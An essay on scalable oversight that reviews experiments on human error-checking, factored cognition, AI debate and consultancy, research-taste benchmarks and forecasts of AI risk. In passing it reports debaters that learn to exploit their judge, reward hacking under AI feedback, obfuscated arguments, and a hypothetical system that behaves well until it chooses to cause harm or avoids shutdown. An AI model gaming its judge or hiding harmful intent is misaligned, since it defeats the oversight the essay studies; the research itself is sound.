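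But people don't always use the time they have. The *BMJ* reviewers had three weeks for each paper. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 review, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on each paper and untrained reviewers about 109. They weren't paid, and they knew the papers were part of a study. Someone whose money or safety depended on the answer would probably have spent longer, as the maze experiment with larger rewards suggests.

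Experiments with lay participants probably underestimate how well experts check what they read. The mathematicians did much better than the students, although both groups spent about the same time reading. Expertise seems to help most when the mistake is visible on the page, as it was in the three clearly wrong proofs. The *BMJ* reviewers were also experts, but they missed some errors that a reader could notice only by thinking about what the paper should have said.

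Experiments with planted errors can overstate or understate how well people check what they read. Nine major errors are far more than a typical paper contains, which makes it easier to find at least one. Some *BMJ* reviewers found out that the test papers came from published articles. A few of them then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

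In ordinary work, errors are rarer and people may be less alert to them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People checking an AI system that is nearly always right may miss its rare mistakes in the same way. Those mistakes may also be harder to see than planted ones if training has favoured mistakes that people overlook, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

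A better experiment would give experts a long, realistic argument with one hidden error and pay them to check it for two weeks. With 20 experts, that would take 1,600 hours of work. If 16 of them found the error, the true detection rate could still plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent.

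## Experiments with debate and with divided questions

Few people can spend two weeks checking one argument. Some researchers have therefore tried to reduce what each person has to read, either by having many people each check a small piece or by having two opposing experts show a judge the parts that matter.

### Factored cognition

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can answer a large question by dividing it into smaller ones, each of which someone can answer without knowing the large question. If it worked, people could check a very long argument without anyone reading all of it.

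*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question that shows how this could be done. In a science-fiction story, an alien ship is carrying off some passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

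If the story has 5,000 words, a coordinator could cut it into ten parts, give each part to a different person, and ask them all:

- Does anyone explain why the passengers must stay unharmed?
- Does anyone mention what the ship's masters want?
- Does this part mention bounty hunters?

Each person needs two or three minutes. One reports that the masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. Another finds that the masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. All ten answer no to the last question. An eleventh person, who reads only these reports, can then choose the right answer.

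A single quotation can be enough to answer either of the first two questions, but the third requires all ten readers because it involves another claim that something doesn't exist. Dividing the story also removes context. Someone who saw only the line about arriving damaged might guess that the masters were bounty hunters. A writer the researchers hired to defend the wrong answer argued the same thing.

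### Ought's experiments

Ought, a nonprofit research group, tried factored cognition with people. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two programs the group built for this, Relay and Mosaic.

Relay is the better documented of the two. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 programmers volunteered in late 2018 to work on puzzles that needed both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Each puzzle would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

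That success rate is less bad than it looks, since many attempts probably ended for lack of another player. The players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had five players or fewer. But the longest chain had 41 players and almost seven hours of work, and it failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn.

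One player recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read the puzzle and the notes. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Relay tested only part of the idea, because every player could see the whole puzzle. Mosaic came closer to testing all of it, since each person saw only one sub-question. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, wrote that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment in which each participant saw a single step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

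Goldhaber thought Relay's results supported few conclusions, because the puzzles, the teams or the software might have been at fault. Ought stopped work on Relay and later turned to language models, building a research assistant called Elicit. The Relay experiments therefore do not show how well people could answer divided questions with practice and better tools.

### Debates about a story

Most debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The first of them, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), asked 194 online workers to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The workers had 90 seconds with the story, enough to read about 7 per cent of it. Some also saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and others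 saw the quotations and a short argument for each answer. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments made no clear difference.

Neither argument included a reply to the other, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 of their best judges up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 72 per cent of the time with the arguments and 75 per cent with only the story and the quotations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

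Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, stopped the judges from reading the story at all. Their debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison they used *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. (The consultancies started months after the debates and involved a somewhat different mix of people, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

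In an average debate the two sides wrote about 3,600 characters, or around 650 words, and quoted 3.5 per cent of the story. Consultants revealed more of the text, but judges had less reason to believe what they said about it. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time, often because the judge never got them to quote the decisive passage. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

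When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the humans. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer alone, and judges still chose the right answer 87 per cent of the time.

About three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. People who can read the whole story get about 89 per cent of such questions right. Each debate transcript had at most 900 words.

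Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time with an AI judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself, which also made an AI judge more accurate.

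### Hidden information and long reasoning

In these experiments, the complete justification for an answer is a story that takes about 21 minutes to read. Reading a 900-word debate instead takes under four minutes, which saves the judge about 17 minutes. That is useful, but many of the justifications people want help with would take months or years to read.

The judges were also able to understand the text but had no access to it. Once a debater produces the right passage, a judge can usually interpret it as well as anyone. A genuine quotation works much like a certificate, since it is hard to find in 5,000 words but easy to check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

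Michael and colleagues counted only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so their judges had to do some reasoning. But a quotation can't settle whether a 300-step derivation is sound, because a judge can see every line and still not find the mistake. The physics debates at OpenAI in 2020 tested this more directly, and Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments there that they couldn't prevent.

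### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about stories the judges could not see. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat asking the weaker model to answer the question itself.

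Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its answer without a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five sets of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

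The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested its criticisms instead of repeating them. When the solutions were programs, a good critic could name an input on which the code failed, and the judge could work through that one case. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues say that five sets of models are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation fits the other results well. Debate seems to work when the critic can point to something short that the judge can check.

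### People judging factual claims

Other experiments asked people about facts they might already have opinions on. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The half who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who only chatted. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

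Recchia and colleagues suspect that simple deference explains some earlier successes too. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people were right more often after short ones than after long ones. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that raises the score but doesn't catch the model's mistakes.

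*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after a debate, but barely changed after a consultancy, in which they heard from a single expert (61 per cent before, 60 after). People with mainstream views lost 7.5 points after a consultancy, so the expert persuaded some of them to abandon correct beliefs. The judges relied on the debaters' account of evidence that can fill many scientific papers.

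Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about little-known scientific developments, such as whether a European fusion reactor had set an energy record or had never produced fusion at all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two answers, using at most 600 words between them. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate but went from 51 to 49 per cent after a consultancy.

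The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, so 58 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. The group's starting score was also unusually low. But two more groups read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, the share of right answers rose from 48 to 59 per cent. This gain is smaller, but it's better evidence that the debates helped. Discussion afterwards made no clear difference. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65 per cent accuracy.

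AI judges did less consistently well on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48.

These questions were hard because people didn't know the facts, and one reliable source would have settled most of them. Carro and colleagues note that the task did not involve long chains of reasoning.

### Comparing the results

The table shows final accuracy for human judges. In the studies by Michael and by Khan, the figures are for the strongest debaters.

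| Study | What judges could read | Comparison group | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story for up to 5 minutes, quotations, arguments | Story and quotations | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | About 650 words of debate | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Up to 900 words of debate | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
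| Rahman and colleagues | A debate | Consultancy | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | AI chat, one argument per side | AI chat | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words of debate | Consultancy | 49% | 58% |

The comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges without arguments could still see the story and well-chosen quotations for both sides, so they already had most of what a debate gives a judge who can't see the text. Another difference, which Arnesen and colleagues point out, is that judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could question the debaters. That seems less important, because Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

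Consultancy is also easy to beat. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than chance. Researchers deliberately chose this rate as a worst case, but the AI systems people use are right much more often.

Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and debates lead a judge to the right answer 84 per cent of the time, whichever side the system took. She would reject about 8 of the 10 wrong answers, but also about 14 of the 90 right ones. She would make fewer mistakes by accepting every answer. But about 98 per cent of the answers she accepted would be right, which is valuable if acting on a wrong answer could do serious harm.

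Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The table supports this, since the clearest gains went to people who couldn't see a story or didn't know some facts. None of these experiments shows that a person can use debate to check an argument that is hard because it is long.

### Training and longer arguments

Developers mainly want to use debate to train models, and the first results with AI judges are mixed. In August 2026, Kenton and a different group of colleagues reported in *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF* that models trained with debate exploited flaws in their grading less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. Other researchers found in 2026 that debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

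Prover-estimator debate is the method designed for long arguments. In it, one side estimates how likely each part of the other's argument is to be true. Nobody seems to have published a test of it with human judges. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it on QuALITY questions, using two copies of a small model (about a billion parameters) as debaters and larger language models in place of the human judge. Training did not produce truthful arguments, and the debaters settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

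Guan and Hou argue that a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because training may not find the honest strategy even when the rules reward it. That could be true, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise good results only when both sides play close to their best and the argument can survive small errors. Models this small are unlikely to play well, so their failure is weak evidence about how current models would do.

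## Which questions for advanced AI have short arguments

Debate can help with a question only if someone could, in principle, set out the answer in steps that people can judge. Nobody has surveyed how many of the questions people want advanced AI to answer meet this condition. Researchers have measured how well people and models judge research proposals, and how much long discussions change people's minds about AI risk. Most of the other evidence is expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

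### What a model knows

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything a model knows. For example, if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, its supervisors should be able to learn what they are. Barnes and Christiano hoped that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument in which a person can follow each step, however long the whole argument is. The model may have reached its answer by a shortcut that no person would understand, as long as there is an argument for the same answer that people can judge.

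The hypothesis could be true and still be of limited use. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in NEXP, which includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. After finding obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano thought realistic debaters could handle only MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can also use randomness. A certificate in MA has to be short enough for the model to write out. The two researchers came to believe that many important decisions have no argument small enough, or robust enough, for people to verify through debate.

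They also doubted whether this would work for knowledge that comes from data, which may have no step-by-step argument short enough to use. For such cases, Christiano proposed a different approach called *learning the prior*, or imitative generalisation.

Suppose a model trained on millions of loans predicts that a certain borrower will default. An AI system writes a guide to borrowers in general, and people judge this guide rather than an argument about the one borrower. They judge how plausible the guide is and how likely each known outcome would be if the guide were right. Training searches for the guide with the highest product of these probabilities.

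Suppose people give the actual outcome of each of 100 past loans a 50 per cent chance without a guide and a 60 per cent chance with one. The guide then makes the whole set of outcomes 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as likely. People should use it unless they find it more than 83 million times less plausible than having no guide. So the data can make up for a weak argument if people can understand the guide. A guide to everything a large model has learned might be far too long for anyone to read.

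### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Jan Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Someone who can't build a phone can still tell which of two phones is better, and a referee spends hours on a paper that took months to write. At the time, Leike led OpenAI's *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If evaluation is also easier in this field, people could let AI systems do most of the research and keep only the good results.

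"Easier" can mean that something takes less work or that it is more reliable. Peer review clearly takes less work, but the *BMJ* reviewers described earlier, who spent about two hours on each paper, missed about 70 per cent of the planted major errors.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used another household product, the portable air conditioner, to make the opposite point. Many have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house through gaps. A second hose would mostly fix this. Buyers feel cold air from the machine and give it five stars, without noticing that it is warming other rooms.

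Wentworth's 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* applies this to research. A customer who doesn't understand a problem can't easily tell whether a contractor has solved it, even if the contractor is an AI. In 2025 he added that plausible work with mistakes nobody catches is a likelier danger than deliberate sabotage. UK AISI makes a similar point, that an AI researcher could be honest but wrong.

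The air conditioner is in one way a weak example for Wentworth, because the argument against it takes only two sentences. Buyers miss the flaw because nobody has pointed it out, but a critic in a debate would have a strong incentive to do so. His case is stronger for flaws that even a critic can't demonstrate.

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* takes a position between the two. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, such as testing whether a training method makes a model lie less, from conceptual research, such as figuring out whether that method would still work on a model clever enough to fake its results. People can evaluate empirical work much as they evaluate other science. For conceptual work, they have no decisive experiment to run or formal proof to check, so they have to rely on whether the argument seems right. Carlsmith thinks automated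 empirical research could come first and help people evaluate conceptual research.

A conceptual argument may fill only a few pages. Someone could read it in 20 minutes and understand every sentence, but still have no good way to check its predictions about how a model that doesn't exist yet would behave.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model has to identify which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

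Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. One prompt asked what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. Four safety researchers, from a group of ten with between six months and four years of experience, scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

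A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. The 92 pairs came from only 50 proposals, some of which appeared in as many as ten pairs.

Scores ranged from about 41 per cent to 60 per cent, with Fable 5 the highest. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, and every model except Fable 5 scored too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing. This was true even of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

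Some of Fable 5's errors came from not following the instructions. The researchers and the models were both told not to reward a proposal merely for answering the prompt, but the models often did so anyway. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about 23 per cent of the 18 pairs from the same prompt, which is much worse than guessing. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

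Newer models haven't clearly done better. Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

### What 77 per cent means

The human figure is an estimate of how often other researchers agreed with the label. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

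It also describes unusually clear cases. These figures from Baig and colleagues show how often two researchers from different discussion pairs preferred the same proposal, when both proposals answered the same prompt:

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
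| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Across all the proposals, experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion made no difference on average. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for the minority of preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion.

Most of the 92 pairs in the final test mix proposals from different prompts, and often no single outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore randomly picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two scores. The comparison matched the label 77 per cent of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent.

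If one proposal in each pair is better and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*, two experts will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Under this model, 53 per cent agreement means that each expert is right about 62 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent agreement means about 87 per cent.

On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match the labels 87 per cent of the time, so a model could score above the human figure by judging proposals better than the experts do. But if the experts share some mistakes, as people in one small field probably do, they are right less often than their agreement suggests. And if they want different things from research, there may be no fact about which proposal is better.

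Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the causes of disagreement. About 37 per cent were problems that more careful work might fix: a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier studies, or the text or prompt was unclear. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work on other models, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. The remaining 19 per cent had other causes.

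Claude based its proposals on human ones that were about 700 words long and took about three minutes to read. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubts that this is enough to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and a week with each proposal would probably have removed most of the misreadings. It would probably have helped less with the 44 per cent of disagreements that came from different expectations and priorities, since the researchers could not have learned from any document how future models will behave.

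### When an experiment gives the score

AI systems do much better when they get real-world feedback on whether they were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate program ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the human standard.

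Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half of the experts' computing time for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. There were only eight problems, so the true share of computing time might be anywhere from 23 to 87 per cent.

*TasteVal* tests choosing good experiments for a fixed problem, while *TASTE* tests choosing which problem deserves four months of someone's time, so the gap between them doesn't come only from the feedback. The gap still fits Carlsmith's distinction. In *TasteVal* nobody has to read the model's reasons, because a better design eventually produces a higher score.

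Other tests of research judgement have to use a substitute for the outcome. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, used how quickly papers gather citations. Models predicted this badly, but citation speed may be a poor measure of whether research was worth doing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a conference and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. It is much larger than *TASTE*, but its labels are also opinions, and reviewers miss problems.

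### Long arguments about AI risk

People disagree even more about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects tested whether long discussion reduces this disagreement. The first was a persuasion tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had incentives to share their best arguments.

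After four months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. The discussion had hardly moved either group towards the other.

Later events haven't shown which group to trust. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI did win gold, so the experts were less wrong about the speed of progress. But across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how much risk they saw. A track record could settle the question only if it included similar catastrophes.

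The second project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the spring of 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on it. Each put in between 25 and 100 hours. The question was the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
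|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

A person can read 360,000 words, or several books, in 25 hours, so these people had time to go through the main arguments. They could also summarise the other side's views well. The length of the arguments therefore doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by about one point.

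The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about the probability of a broader set of harms, including very low wellbeing, over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things would happen and how well people would respond, which nobody can look up or derive from premises both sides accept.

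These projects may make such disagreements look harder to resolve than they are. The institute chose people for the second project because they already disagreed strongly, and readers without firm opinions might have changed their minds more. But after reading both sides, those readers would still have to choose between forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 150.

### Sorting the questions

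The table groups questions people might ask an AI system by what could justify an answer. *M* marks an entry based on a measurement or count, often from a single example, and *J* marks one based on judgement. The second column has no marks because it only describes the justification.

| Question | Justification | Written length | Expanded length | Who can check it | Do outcomes correct errors in time? |
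|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this formal statement true? | A precise statement and a formal proof | 76,000 lines for the shortest formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis so far (M) | Over 50,000 definitions and results behind the statements alone (M) | A program checks the proof and a person the statement (M) | Rarely needed, since a program finds errors first (J) |
| Will this program behave as intended? | A specification, with a proof or test results | 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of seL4 (M) | Also the hardware and whatever the specification omits (J) | A program for stated properties, a person for the specification (M) | Often, but not for rare or hidden failures (J) |
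| What does this repeatable experiment show? | A method, data and an analysis | A few thousand words (J) | The data, which took more than 100 person-years in one physics case (M) | Reviewers, who miss most planted errors (M), or a team that repeats it (J) | Yes, if someone repeats it (J) |
| Will this happen within a few months? | A forecaster's rationale | Median of 35 words (M) | Unknown, since much of it is background knowledge (J) | Readers, but not well (M) | Yes (M) |
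| What is wrong with this patient? | Findings and an expert's interpretation | Median note of 642 words (M) | Median record of 58,662 words in emergency departments (M), plus research and trained perception (J) | A second expert who repeats the diagnosis (M) | Sometimes, but many errors never come to light (J) |
| Is this AI system or research plan safe? | Tests, company records and predictions about future behaviour | About 700 words for a proposal, 186 pages for one risk report (M) | Unknown, and nobody has written some of it down (J) | A few specialists, who often disagree about proposals (M) | Perhaps only after serious harm (J) |

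Five of the six written lengths are based on measurements, but written length is a poor predictor of how hard an answer is to check. Readers are bad at judging the shortest justifications in the table, which are for forecasts, while programs check the longest, which are formal proofs, within minutes or hours.

The last column matters most where the argument is weak. A chemist may have no good argument that an AI-designed drug will work, because the design came from patterns in data. She can still run a trial, and if enough patients recover, she doesn't need the argument. Many things people hope to get from advanced AI, such as better batteries or new medicines, can also be tested without a good argument that they will work. A trial can miss rare or delayed harms, but people have long experience of running trials.

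This isn't possible for safety questions if the first failure could be a disaster. In UK AISI's sketch of a safety case based on debate, developers would need to show four things: that training had taught the system to debate well, that the debates rewarded correct answers, that the system would behave similarly once in use, and that being correct most of the time is enough.

The last claim is harder than it looks. If training guarantees that a system is wrong at most once in 10,000 answers, up to 100 answers in a million could be wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, most will probably do little harm. But a capable system with harmful goals could behave well 999,900 times and choose when to cause harm the other 100 times. UK AISI considers this the worst case, and notes that the usual mathematical guarantees treat mistakes as random. It also thinks a full formal proof of safety may be impractical.

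People can sometimes replace a question from the bottom of the table with one from higher up. For example, they can prove that a piece of code an AI system wrote never makes a certain kind of memory error, or test whether the system cheats on a set of tasks, even though they can't prove that the system is safe. Somebody then has to argue that the narrower answers are good evidence about the broad question. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods, so a method could pass every test that people can check and still fail on other tasks.
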